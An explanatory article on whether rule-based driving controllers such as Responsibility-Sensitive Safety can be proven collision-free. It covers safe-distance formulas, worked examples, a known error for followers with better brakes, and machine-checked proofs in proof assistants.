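# Safe distance in traffic: can rule-based driving controllers be proven collision-free?

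## What is the safe-distance problem, and what would a proof of safety show?

The safe-distance problem is to determine how much room a vehicle must leave behind the one ahead so that it can still stop in time if the other brakes. Human drivers rely on habit and rules of thumb, but a self-driving car needs an exact answer because its software has to turn measured gaps and speeds into a braking command many times a second. If the software follows a fixed rule, one can try to prove that the rule avoids collision in every situation that a stated model of traffic allows, which is a stronger standard than a good driving record.

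The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules published in 2017 by researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The problem is much older, and its simplest version involves only two cars.

### Two cars in one lane

Two cars drive along a straight, single-lane road, the follower behind the leader. Each has a position, a speed and an acceleration, and its engine and brakes limit how hard it can accelerate or brake. Neither car reverses. The follower is the "own vehicle" ("ego vehicle" in the literature), whose controller is under analysis. The controller is the program that sets the vehicle's acceleration and steering from what it observes, though only the acceleration matters in a single lane. The controller has no influence over the leader.

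A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2b). Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the braking distance. The motoring organisation RAC lists the official British braking distances as 14 metres at 30 mph and 55 metres at 60 mph, which fit the formula well with b at roughly 6.5 m/s².

Before braking begins, the car continues at speed v for a response time ρ and covers a further distance vρ. The British figures are based on a response time of 0.67 seconds. The road safety charity Brake asked the research organisation TRL to check that number against the academic literature, and TRL found an average of 1.5 seconds for human drivers.

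Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), both can brake at 6 m/s², and the follower has a response time of one second. The follower travels 30 metres while responding and 75 metres while braking, for a total of 105 metres. If the leader stopped instantly, the gap would have to exceed 105 metres. But a braking leader also travels 75 metres before it stops, so any gap above 30 metres is enough. The required distance therefore depends heavily on how hard the leader can brake. The RSS distance formula also subtracts the leader's braking distance from the follower's stopping distance, but it allows for unequal speeds, unequal brakes and a follower that is still accelerating when the danger begins.

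### Rules for human drivers

The British Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* gives two rules for the gap between vehicles, which differ at high speed. Drivers should never get closer than the overall stopping distance. They should also leave a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. At 40 mph, both distances are about 36 metres. At 70 mph, the overall stopping distance is 96 metres, but a vehicle travels only 63 metres in two seconds.

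The disagreement comes from an unstated assumption about how quickly the leader can stop. A driver who keeps the full stopping distance can cope with a leader that stops dead, while one who keeps two seconds at motorway speed relies on the leader also needing some distance to stop. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, a time gap of two seconds (distance divided by the follower's speed) gives the follower up to two seconds to respond, whatever the speed. If the leader has much better brakes, the same gap may leave no time to respond.

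In some places, the law imposes a related duty that applies even when there is no vehicle ahead. Ohio Revised Code's *Speed limits* forbids driving too fast to stop "within the assured clear distance ahead", and the Highway Code has a similar rule about the distance a driver can see to be clear. These rules limit speed on an empty road at night as well as in traffic.

A mathematical version of the car-following rule appeared decades before self-driving cars. In *A Behavioural Car-Following Model for Computer Simulation*, Gipps (1981) wanted simulated traffic to behave like real traffic. Once per reaction time, each simulated driver picks a new speed, as fast as the driver's wishes and the car's acceleration permit but slow enough to stop behind the leader if the leader brakes hard. The driver cannot observe how hard the leader is willing to brake and has to estimate it. Gipps also added a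 small extra delay as a margin, because without it a simulated car would approach a stop line at full speed and then brake at its limit.

In an appendix, Gipps proved that a driver using this rule can stay safe indefinitely if their speed and gap satisfy the stopping condition now, the margin is half the reaction time, and the estimate of the leader's braking is not too low. At each step, the driver can reach a speed that satisfies the condition again without braking harder than they prefer. If the estimate is too low, the proof no longer holds and the driver has to brake harder than they would like.

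### What a safety claim contains

Gipps's result has the same form as all the later theorems: for every allowed starting state and every admissible behaviour of the other road users, no collision ever occurs. "Admissible behaviour" means the motions that the model allows the others to make. The designer fixes the controller first, and the leader may then do anything in the admissible set, including whatever is hardest for that controller to handle. A test drive samples one behaviour from one starting state, whereas the theorem covers infinitely many of both, with no time limit.

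Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, write it in a logic designed for such systems. Stripped of detail, their formula reads:

start condition → [(control; motion)*] no collision

The arrow means "if … then". The star means that a control decision followed by a stretch of motion repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Together, they mean that if the start condition holds, no run of any length ends in a collision.

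A safety proof depends on the controller, the admissible behaviour and the model of motion, and changing any of them makes it a different theorem. In the highway model of Prebet and colleagues, when the own vehicle drives behind, they are as follows.

| Part | What the model contains | Examples outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Any acceleration that passes a stopping check; failing that, braking at a guaranteed minimum rate or harder. A new decision at least every T seconds | A late decision; brakes weaker than the guaranteed minimum |
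| Admissible behaviour | Any acceleration of the other car between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration, changing at any moment | Harder braking than the assumed maximum; a third car cutting in |
| Motion | One straight lane, speeds between zero and a limit, two cars of known length | Reversing; bends |

Prebet and colleagues exclude starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable, because no controller could prevent it. They require that if the leader braked as hard as it could and the follower braked at its guaranteed minimum, the follower would stop more than a car's length behind the leader's stopping point, with position measured at one fixed point on each car.

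A safety theorem can easily be true but worthless if its model allows other cars too few behaviours. For example, if the leader never brakes, almost any gap is safe. Allowing more behaviours makes the theorem more useful but harder to prove, and allowing too many makes it false, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot escape if the others close in. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to RSS for logicians, Hasuo (2022) requires the follower to cope with a leader that makes an emergency stop, but not with one that is struck by a comet and stops instantly.

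### Invariants

Checking each moment separately cannot prove safety over unlimited time. The standard method is to use an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step of the system preserves, and that rules out collision.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a deliberately unrealistic car whose controller sets its velocity directly. The car's position p must stay positive, as if there were a wall at zero. The controller acts at least once every T seconds and may choose only a velocity v for which p + Tv is greater than zero. If the car is 10 metres from the wall and T is one second, it may move towards the wall at 9 m/s but not at 10. Until the next decision, the car stays between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so it cannot reach the wall. Its position is still positive at the next decision, and the same argument applies again, which makes p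 > 0 the invariant.

Real cars cannot change speed instantly, so "the cars are not touching" is not an invariant for them. A fast follower one metre behind a hard-braking leader is not touching it yet, but soon will be. The invariant must also include the speeds, as in "the gap is large enough for the follower to stop, even if the leader brakes as hard as the model allows". This invariant requires the gap to be at least the safe distance. Hasuo regards it as crucial that an RSS rule replaces a question about the future with a condition that a computer can check from present positions and speeds.

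A proof of safety sometimes only needs to examine the edge of the safe region. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) does this for a follower in a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. It defines a safety margin and computes how fast the margin changes when it reaches zero. That rate is v₀(1 + u₀/ā), where v₀ is the leader's speed, u₀ its acceleration and ā a fixed braking rate. As long as the leader neither reverses nor brakes harder than ā, the rate is never negative, so the margin cannot drop below zero. If the leader brakes harder than ā while moving forward, the rate becomes negative and the proof no longer applies.

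A car that leaves an invariant set will not necessarily crash. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) describes such a set for a simple cruise controller that keeps a constant time gap. In this set, the distance is at least a standstill distance plus a fixed time multiplied by the speed. The motion stays collision-free from every state in the set. Many states outside it also lead to collision-free motion, but this depends on the starting gaps and speeds and on what the leader does, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

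### Why not just count miles?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, argued that for fatal accidents, counting crashes on the road and comparing the result with human drivers is a hopeless alternative to a proof. It put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and supposed that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Changing even one line of the planning software might introduce a new failure, so the count would have to start again after each change.

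Their supporting lemma is about a system that has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour. The chance that it runs for 1/p hours without one is (1 − p)^(1/p), which they show is at least e⁻², or about 14%. For very small p, it is closer to 37%. So driving 30 billion miles without a death would not reliably distinguish a car that meets the target from one that never crashes, or from one that is somewhat worse than the target. For the usual 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive roughly three times that distance without a death, so the 30 billion figure is, if anything, too low.

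Kalra and Paddock reached figures of a similar size in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which would occupy existing test fleets for decades or centuries. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND, Mobileye and Volvo estimates all rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not apply to the lemma above, which multiplies the probabilities directly. The required mileage depends mainly on the safety target. The RSS authors chose the factor of a thousand, inspired by air bags and aviation. By the same arithmetic, matching human drivers would take about 30 million miles.

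Waymo's robotaxis have since gone well past that. By the end of June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. This is good evidence that mileage can show how self-driving cars compare with human drivers, at least for injuries, which are far more common than deaths. But the total is still less than 1% of 30 billion miles, so the argument holds for its original target.

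Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the cheaper substitutes. Miles driven on empty roads are a poor test of how a car deals with other drivers. Simulated miles are only as reliable as the simulator, and a simulator that correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving program may fail on the next. The new program might, very rarely, make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled. A proof does not depend on sampling. After a software update, engineers need to show that the new version still obeys the rule, but they don't have to prove the theorem about the rule again.

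The RSS theorems assume that a car's hardware and software work as designed, and address whether the car then makes safe decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "nominal safety". They contrast it with "functional safety", which deals with hardware failures and software bugs and for which the car industry has an established standard, ISO 26262. A car with flawless electronics can still follow too closely if its designers chose a bad rule.

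## How large must the gap be, and why is it enough?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the RSS safe distance from one emergency on a single-lane road. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower is accelerating at that moment, takes some time to react, and then brakes, perhaps less hard than the leader. The gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper.

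### The formula

Four parameters describe the emergency:

- ρ is the follower's longest response time.
- a_max is the strongest acceleration the follower may apply during that time.
- b_min is the braking that the follower guarantees afterwards, though it may brake harder.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the follower has to expect from the leader.

With v_r for the speed of the rear car and v_f for the speed of the front car, the safe distance is

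d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

During the response time, the follower covers v_r ρ at its current speed and another ½ a_max ρ² because it is accelerating. At the end of that time its speed is v_r + ρ a_max, and the third term is the braking distance from that higher speed. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance, as in the simpler example with equal brakes.

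Suppose both cars again travel at 30 m/s, but the leader can brake at 8 m/s². In setting A, the follower reacts slowly and brakes gently, with ρ = 1 s and b_min = 4 m/s². In setting B, it reacts faster and brakes harder, with ρ = 0.5 s and b_min = 6 m/s². Both settings use a_max = 2 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Setting A (metres) | Setting B (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at current speed | 30 | 15 |
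| Extra distance from accelerating | 1 | 0.25 |
| Follower's braking distance | 128 | 80.08 |
| Minus leader's braking distance | −56.25 | −56.25 |
| Safe distance | 102.75 | 39.08 |

These distances correspond to time gaps of about 3.4 and 1.3 seconds, one above and one below the two-second rule. Braking strength accounts for more of the difference than response time. In setting A, raising only b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² reduces the distance to about 60 metres, while halving only the response time reduces it to about 79 metres. A set of example values from Hasuo combines a very short response time of 0.3 seconds with gentle braking at 4 m/s². At 30 m/s, this still requires a gap of about 70 metres, or 2.3 seconds.

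Allowing the follower to accelerate increases the required gap by more than the small figure in the second row of the table. In setting A, the total increase is 16.5 metres, almost all of it because the follower starts braking from 32 m/s instead of 30.

When the leader is much faster than the follower, the sum can be negative. In setting A, it is −27.25 metres if the follower drives at only 10 m/s. The "max" then sets the safe distance to zero, so any gap is enough. An infinite b_max, by contrast, represents a leader that stops instantly. The follower would then need to keep its full stopping distance of 159 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally with gaps that long.

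### Why two moments are enough

The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. This is not obviously enough, because the cars could collide before they stop. The proof has to rule out an earlier collision for every way the leader could brake and every way the follower could respond.

The first step is to show that only the emergency described above needs checking. If the leader brakes more gently than b_max, it is at every moment at least as far along the road as under full braking. If the follower accelerates less than a_max, or later brakes harder than b_min, it is never further along than in the emergency. So the gap is always at least as large as in that case.

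The second step concerns the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's. During the response time, the follower speeds up while the leader slows down, so the closing speed rises. Once both cars are braking, the leader slows at b_max and the follower at the lower rate b_min, so the closing speed keeps rising until one of them stops. Therefore, once the follower is faster than the leader, it stays faster until it stops.

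Hasuo considers the few remaining patterns. If the follower is faster throughout, the gap shrinks until the follower stops. If the follower starts out slower and becomes faster, the gap first grows and then shrinks. If the follower is slower throughout, the gap only grows. In every pattern, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the follower comes to rest. It must be positive at both moments, and the formula ensures that it is.

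In setting A, the emergency begins with a gap of 102.75 metres. After one second, the follower is travelling at 32 m/s, the leader has slowed to 22 m/s, and the gap is 97.75 metres. The leader stops after 3.75 seconds, when the gap is about 55 metres and the follower is still travelling at 21 m/s. The follower stops after nine seconds with its bumper just touching the leader's, so any larger starting gap would have left some space between them.

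### From one emergency to a whole drive

The argument so far covers one emergency, but a drive may contain any number, and the leader can brake, speed up and brake again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result to such drives with a rule about when the follower has to act.

Under RSS, a situation on a single-lane road is dangerous when the gap is not safe. On wider roads, it is dangerous only when the sideways distance is unsafe too. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the follower must make the "proper response". For a time ρ, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_max. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder for as long as the danger lasts. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off. The leader's only duty is not to brake harder than b_max.

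The proof that the follower never hits the leader is by induction. It divides the drive into stretches and shows that each stretch begins safely and contains no collision.

1. Before the follower first sets off, it is standing still. It cannot run into anything, and the leader does not reverse into it. The rule forbids it to set off in a dangerous situation, so the first stretch begins safely.
2. Suppose that the situation is safe at some later time. If it stays safe for ever, there is no collision, because two cars have to come dangerously close before they can touch.
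3. Otherwise there is a first moment of danger. Gaps and speeds change continuously, so at that moment the gap has only just shrunk to the safe distance. The follower starts its proper response, and the calculation for a single emergency applies. It rules out a collision until the situation is safe again or the follower has stopped.
4. If the situation is safe again, a new stretch begins and the argument returns to step 2. If the follower has stopped, it waits. The leader does not reverse into it, and the follower sets off only when the gap is safe, which also begins a new stretch.

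All four parameters enter at step 3. The calculation there no longer holds if the leader brakes harder than b_max, or if the follower reacts later than ρ or brakes more weakly than b_min. Steps 1 and 4 require the assumption that the leader never reverses, because the follower is standing still at those steps and cannot protect itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of two cars driving slowly up a hill, where the front car rolls backwards into the one behind. By common sense the front car is to blame, so they leave reversing out of the single-lane proof and treat it separately.

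The gap can fall well below the safe distance while the proper response is under way, and this does not contradict the proof. In setting A, the gap after one second was 97.75 metres, but the formula applied afresh to the new speeds would give 147.25. The fresh calculation would allow the follower another second of response time, which it has already used up. A weaker condition holds throughout. If x_r is the position of the follower's front bumper and x_f that of the leader's rear bumper, then

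x_r + v_r²/(2 b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2 b_max)

In words, the follower's stopping point is never beyond the leader's. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses this condition as the invariant in its machine-checked proof of the rule.

RSS has a separate rule for two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, for example on a narrow road. Both must brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each travels during its response time. With both cars at 30 m/s and the parameters of setting A, this distance is 318 metres, about three times the safe following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side to brake harder, so the formula uses a lower guaranteed braking rate for the car driving in the correct direction.

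### When the follower has better brakes

The step about the closing speed assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. In the RSS paper, this condition appears only in the middle of the proof, where the follower slows down at a rate "a_min,brake < a_max,brake", and not in the definition of the safe distance or the statement of the lemma. Hasuo states the condition and calls it crucial, and Strauss and Mitsch include it among the assumptions of their theorem. The step also works if the two braking rates are equal, because the closing speed then stays constant while both cars brake. But if b_min is larger than b_max, the formula can give a distance that is too short.

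A follower travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 56.25 metres to stop if it reacts instantly. A leader travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But if the cars start 10 metres apart and brake at the same moment, the equations of motion predict a collision after about 1.4 seconds. The table shows the predicted motion.

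| Time (seconds) | Follower's speed (m/s) | Leader's speed (m/s) | Calculated gap (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 22 | 16 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 3.75 | 0 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |

In the calculation, the follower passes through the leader, drops back and stops 3.75 metres behind it. Real cars would collide after about 1.4 seconds, with the follower still about 4.5 m/s faster. The cars are closest when their speeds are equal, after 2.5 seconds. By then the follower has gained 12.5 metres on the leader, so the starting gap must be more than 12.5 metres, which is twice what the formula gives.

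Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, reported this problem after a joint project to check and improve RSS. Comparing stopping distances had confirmed the original formula, and the error came to light only when they modelled the braking itself. Their correction adds a second distance for a follower that has better brakes and is still the faster car when its response time ends. If w is the closing speed at that moment, the distance works out as

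(v_r − v_f) ρ + ½ (a_max + b_max) ρ² + w²/(2 (b_min − b_max))

The first two terms are the ground the follower gains during the response time, and the third is the ground it gains from then until the speeds are equal. The follower has to keep the larger of this distance and the original one.

The error shrinks as the response time grows. If the follower in the example takes half a second to react and holds its speed during that time, the original formula gives 21.25 metres, but the correct distance is 23.5 metres. At response times of 1.25 seconds or more, the follower no longer stops before the leader, so the original formula is correct. The formula is therefore wrong mainly for cars with quick controllers and good brakes, which self-driving cars are supposed to have.

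Whether this problem arises in practice depends on how engineers choose b_max. If they assume that every leader can brake as hard as a good passenger car, b_min will normally be lower and the formula holds. If they try to shorten the gap behind a loaded truck by basing b_max on the truck's weaker brakes, b_min can exceed b_max. Engineers can stay safe simply by entering a b_min no higher than b_max, because braking harder than the formula assumes never makes the follower less safe. But in the example, this would raise the distance to 62.5 metres, when 12.5 metres would be enough.

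The condition also matters in a queue of cars that share the same parameters, because a car in the middle is both a follower and a leader. As a follower it may have to brake at b_min or harder, and as a leader it must not brake harder than b_max. If b_min were larger than b_max, the car could not obey both rules.

### Covering every case

Three years before this correction, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff solved the problem for a follower that reacts instantly (*A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, 2016). They started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty that requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but gives no figure. They wanted a formula that a court or a computer could apply, whichever car has the better brakes.

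Their analysis depends on where the follower would stop if both cars braked fully now:

- If the follower would stop short of the leader's present position, there is no collision, whatever the leader does. The gap is then larger than the follower's full braking distance.
- If the follower would stop at or beyond the leader's stopping point, there must be a collision, because at some moment the follower would have to get past the leader.
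- If the follower would stop somewhere between the leader's present position and its stopping point, there may or may not be a collision on the way.

Rizaldi and colleagues prove that in the uncertain case, shown in the table above, a collision happens exactly when four conditions all hold: the follower brakes harder than the leader, it starts faster, it would stop sooner, and the gap is no more than the square of the speed difference divided by twice the difference in braking rates. In the example, this limit is 10²/(2 × 4), or 12.5 metres. If any of the four conditions is false, comparing the stopping points gives the right answer.

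The correction by Koopman and colleagues omits the condition about which car stops first, so its distance is longer than necessary in some situations. Suppose the leader in the example were travelling at 10 m/s instead of 20. It would stop after 2.5 seconds and the follower after 3.75. The two speeds would never be equal while both cars were moving, and any gap over 43.75 metres would be enough. The corrected formula gives 50. This error is on the safe side, but the distance is exact only if the formula accounts for the order in which the cars stop.

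Rizaldi and colleagues turned their analysis into a short program and proved that it reports a safe distance if and only if no collision would follow. Most of the earlier formulas they compared it with consider only stopping points, including Gipps's formula when its reaction time is set to zero. Only Wilson's 2001 analysis of collision warnings also contained the distance for a follower that stops first.

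They then ran the program on recordings of traffic on US Highway 101, with almost four million measurements of a vehicle and the one in front of it. The data did not include braking rates, so they estimated these from typical tyre friction, at 7.84 m/s² for cars and 6.86 m/s² for trucks. The distance was safe in 99.74% of the measurements. When they allowed for errors in the data, the share that the program could confirm as safe fell, reaching 91% at the largest error they tried. These figures make human drivers look safer than they are, because the calculation assumes that drivers react instantly. Any realistic delay would lengthen the required distance and lower the share of measurements that count as safe.

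The 2016 paper left the response time for future work. Rizaldi and Immler (2026) include it in the computer-checked proof that accompanies the paper, again for any combination of braking strengths. They assume that the following car keeps a constant speed until it starts to brake, whereas in RSS it may accelerate during the response time. Their safe distances are therefore somewhat shorter than those of RSS for the same response time.

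### In what sense the distance is minimal

Strauss and Mitsch show that the RSS safe distance is no longer than the rule requires, provided that b_min is below b_max. They prove that if the two cars start closer than this distance by an amount ε, however small, at least one permitted course of events ends in a collision. This is the original emergency, in which the follower accelerates at a_max for the whole response time while the leader brakes at b_max, and the follower then brakes at exactly b_min. The follower's calculated stopping point is ε beyond the leader's.

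At exactly the safe distance, the same emergency ends with the cars at rest and their bumpers touching. Strauss and Mitsch count only overlap as a collision, so this does not affect their theorem. If touching also counts, the formula needs a small added margin. The induction needs the same margin because the gap has already shrunk to the safe distance when the response begins.

The minimum distance depends on how the follower is required to respond. In setting A, it may accelerate during the one-second response time and must then brake at 4 m/s². If it were not allowed to accelerate during the response time, 86.25 metres would be enough. If it also had to brake at 8 m/s², as hard as the leader, the distance would fall to 30 metres. A designer can therefore shorten the gap by making the follower's requirements stricter, as long as the car can meet them.

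For the same reason, "dangerous" in RSS is a much weaker claim than "unsafe" in the program of Rizaldi and colleagues. Their program reports a distance as unsafe only if the cars are certain to collide when both brake fully from that moment. In RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as some permitted behaviour could lead to a collision. With both cars at 30 m/s in setting A, the situation becomes dangerous at a gap of 102.75 metres. Yet if both cars braked at 8 m/s² and the follower reacted instantly, they would not collide, whatever the gap.

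## Which collision-freedom proofs have been checked by machine?

The RSS distance formula can be too short when b_min exceeds b_max, and two years passed before Koopman and colleagues reported the error. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, makes such gaps much harder to overlook. It rejects a step that needs b_min ≤ b_max until someone states that condition. Several research groups have used proof assistants to show that cars following a distance rule do not collide.

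People still have to supply the main idea of a proof, which for cars is the invariant. Platzer explains in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) that no single algorithm can decide, for every system that combines software with physical motion, whether it is safe, even if the systems are very simple.

### A car as a program

Control software sets a new acceleration at separate moments. Between those moments, a car's position and speed change continuously. A hybrid program describes both kinds of change, and differential dynamic logic is a language for stating what holds after every run of such a program. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, modelled two cars in one lane with a hybrid program. With d for the safe distance, it reads:

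```
leader:    a_f := *; ?(−b_max ≤ a_f ≤ a_max)

follower:  ( a_r := *; ?(−b_max ≤ a_r ≤ −b_min) )
         ∪ ( ?(gap > d); a_r := *; ?(−b_max ≤ a_r ≤ a_max) )
         ∪ ( ?(v_r = 0); a_r := 0 )

motion:    t := 0; { x_r′ = v_r, v_r′ = a_r,
                     x_f′ = v_f, v_f′ = a_f, t′ = 1
                     & v_r ≥ 0, v_f ≥ 0, t ≤ ρ }
```

The symbol ":= *" assigns any value, and "?" discards the run if the condition after it is false. The sign ∪ marks a choice. The follower may always brake, may do anything within its limits if the gap is large enough, and may stay put if it has stopped. In the last part, a prime means "rate of change", and the conditions after "&" must hold throughout the motion. The three parts repeat any number of times.

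The leader's test contains the assumptions about the other driver. If b_max is 8 m/s², the theorem does not cover a run in which the leader brakes at 9 m/s², because that run fails the test. The response time ρ is the longest period between two decisions. If the gap becomes unsafe just after a decision, the follower may carry on for up to ρ seconds before it has to brake.

### Why the invariant survives every loop

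The central step is to show that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant. The argument may use only the invariant and fixed facts such as the brake limits, not the starting positions or speeds, because these can change during the first pass. In *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, Renshaw, Loos and Platzer (2011) printed a version of the loop rule that kept the starting facts as assumptions. They later published an erratum because that version can prove false statements. Their software had always used the correct rule, so their results stood.

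The invariant for two cars, from the previous section, is

x_r + v_r²/(2 b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2 b_max)

The two sides are the stopping points of the follower, braking at b_min, and of the leader, braking at b_max. Both points move in a simple way. If the follower drives with a constant acceleration a_r, its stopping point moves by (1 + a_r/b_min) times the distance the car covers. The same holds for the leader with a_f and b_max. Each option in the program is then easy to check:

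- **The leader does anything allowed.** Its acceleration is at least −b_max, so the factor (1 + a_f/b_max) is never negative. The leader's stopping point stays where it is or moves forward.
- **The follower makes the proper response.** Its acceleration is −b_min or lower, so its factor is zero or negative. Its stopping point stays where it is or moves back.
- **The follower has stopped and stays put.** Its stopping point does not move.
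- **The follower drives freely.** Its stopping point may move forward, but by no more than (1 + a_max/b_min)(v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ²) before the next decision. The safe distance already includes this amount.

Setting A from the previous section, with both cars at 30 m/s, shows how the last case works. The invariant alone requires a gap of 56.25 metres, while the safe distance is 102.75 metres, which leaves a reserve of 46.5 metres. In one second at full acceleration, the follower covers 31 metres, and its stopping point moves forward by 1.5 times that distance, or 46.5 metres. Free driving can therefore use up the whole reserve but no more, and the follower has to brake at the next decision.

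The order of the stopping points alone does not rule out a collision, because a slow car could be a few metres in front of a fast one and still have the nearer stopping point. The invariant must therefore also state that the follower is behind the leader, and this must remain true after every loop. Suppose the bumpers met while the cars were moving. The gap would be closing or steady, so the follower would be at least as fast as the leader. But when the positions are equal, the invariant requires v_r²/b_min ≤ v_f²/b_max. Since b_min is less than b_max, the follower would have to be slower than the leader, which is a contradiction. This argument does not cover two cars that come to rest with their bumpers touching, but a strict inequality in the invariant excludes that case.

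Renshaw and colleagues at first left out of their invariant the condition that the follower is behind the lead car. Their software still accepted the proof, because the shorter invariant holds after every loop iteration. They added the condition when they noticed that their result did not obviously rule out a collision. A proof assistant checks only that a statement follows from the model, so people have to check that it is the statement they wanted to prove.

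After the software has worked through the program, a set of inequalities between real numbers remains. An algorithm can always decide whether they hold, but its running time can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. Renshaw and colleagues found that irrelevant facts could slow the algorithm by a factor of more than a thousand, so part of their work was specifying which facts the software should ignore.

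### From two cars to a whole lane

Loos and colleagues proved the two-car theorem in KeYmaera, a proof assistant for hybrid programs. Their distance condition, published six years before RSS, is algebraically equivalent to the RSS formula.

They then extended the result to a lane with any number of cars. It holds if every car obeys the distance rule as a follower and, as a leader, never brakes harder than b_max, the limit that the car behind assumes. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. Under this contract, no car gets caught between one in front that slows down and one behind that speeds up, and delays don't add up along the line until, say, the tenth car reacts to an emergency far too late.

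Suppose the first of three cars makes an emergency stop, and the second responds a second later. For the third car, the second is like any other leader that carries on for a second and then brakes within the limit. The third car's gap is large enough for that, as it is for anything else the second car may do. The third car's response time starts only when its own gap becomes unsafe, so the second car's delay does not use up any of it.

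The contract assumes that no car slows down faster than b_max, but a car that hits something does. The theorem then no longer applies to the car behind it, and if that car crashes too, the theorem no longer applies to the next one either.

Loos and colleagues also prove that each car is safely behind every car ahead of it, not just the nearest one. With the cars numbered from the back, this follows from a chain of inequalities:

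x₁ + v₁²/(2 b_min) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2 b_max) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2 b_min) ≤ x₃ + v₃²/(2 b_max)

The first and last steps follow from the invariant for neighbouring cars, and the middle step holds because b_min is no larger than b_max. So if the second car changes lanes, the third becomes the first car's new leader, and the invariant already holds between them.

A car may therefore leave a lane at any time, but it may enter one only where the invariant holds in front of it and behind it. A highway is a set of such lanes. A car that changes lanes first appears in the new lane, occupies both for a while, and then disappears from the old one. Loos and colleagues chose a condition that doesn't require other cars to make room, because such requirements can conflict. If two cars merge at the same time, one in front of a third car and one behind it, the third might have to slow down and speed up at once.

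The entry condition requires the invariant but not the full safe distance, so at 30 m/s in setting A a car may enter a gap with only 57 metres in front of it and 57 metres behind. The car behind must then brake immediately. It can do so in the model because every car makes a new decision after each entry, before anything moves. A real driver would need time to notice the entering car. There is less than one metre to spare, and in one second at a steady 30 m/s the driver's stopping point would move forward by 30 metres. The theorem therefore suits cars that announce lane changes by radio better than cars that have to detect them by sight.

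KeYmaera checked only the two-car theorem, despite the paper's subtitle, "Hybrid, Distributed, and Now Formally Verified". Renshaw and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, describe the extension to many cars as a formal proof done entirely by hand. They wrote a new proof assistant, KeYmaeraD, to mechanise it. Its logic allows statements about all cars at once, however many there are. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) sets out this logic and uses it to prove that cars do not collide while new ones keep appearing on the road.

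The KeYmaeraD proof covers any number of cars in one straight lane, including cars that enter and leave. The proof script is about 400 lines long and ran in 40 seconds on a laptop. Its model is simpler than the one in the hand proof, which covers several lanes and cars with unequal brakes. In the KeYmaeraD model, all cars brake at the same rate, and every car has access to the position and speed of every other car in the lane.

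### Proofs of the RSS rules

Two groups published machine-checked proofs of RSS itself in 2023. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, with a theory of processes that run side by side. Each car is a process that, at every step, picks an acceleration RSS allows and holds it until the next step. A step can have any length below ρ, however short, so every moment of a drive is the end of some permitted step, and the proof also rules out collisions between decisions.

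Crisafulli and colleagues regard the original RSS paper as a milestone but found fault with its proof. In their reading, the proof relies on the inference that two cars cannot have collided during an interval if the leader is ahead at the start and at the end. That does not follow, because the follower's calculated position could pass the leader's and drop back in between. They proved the theorem in a different way. Their invariant requires the gap to be larger than both zero and v_r²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max), which combines the two conditions described above.

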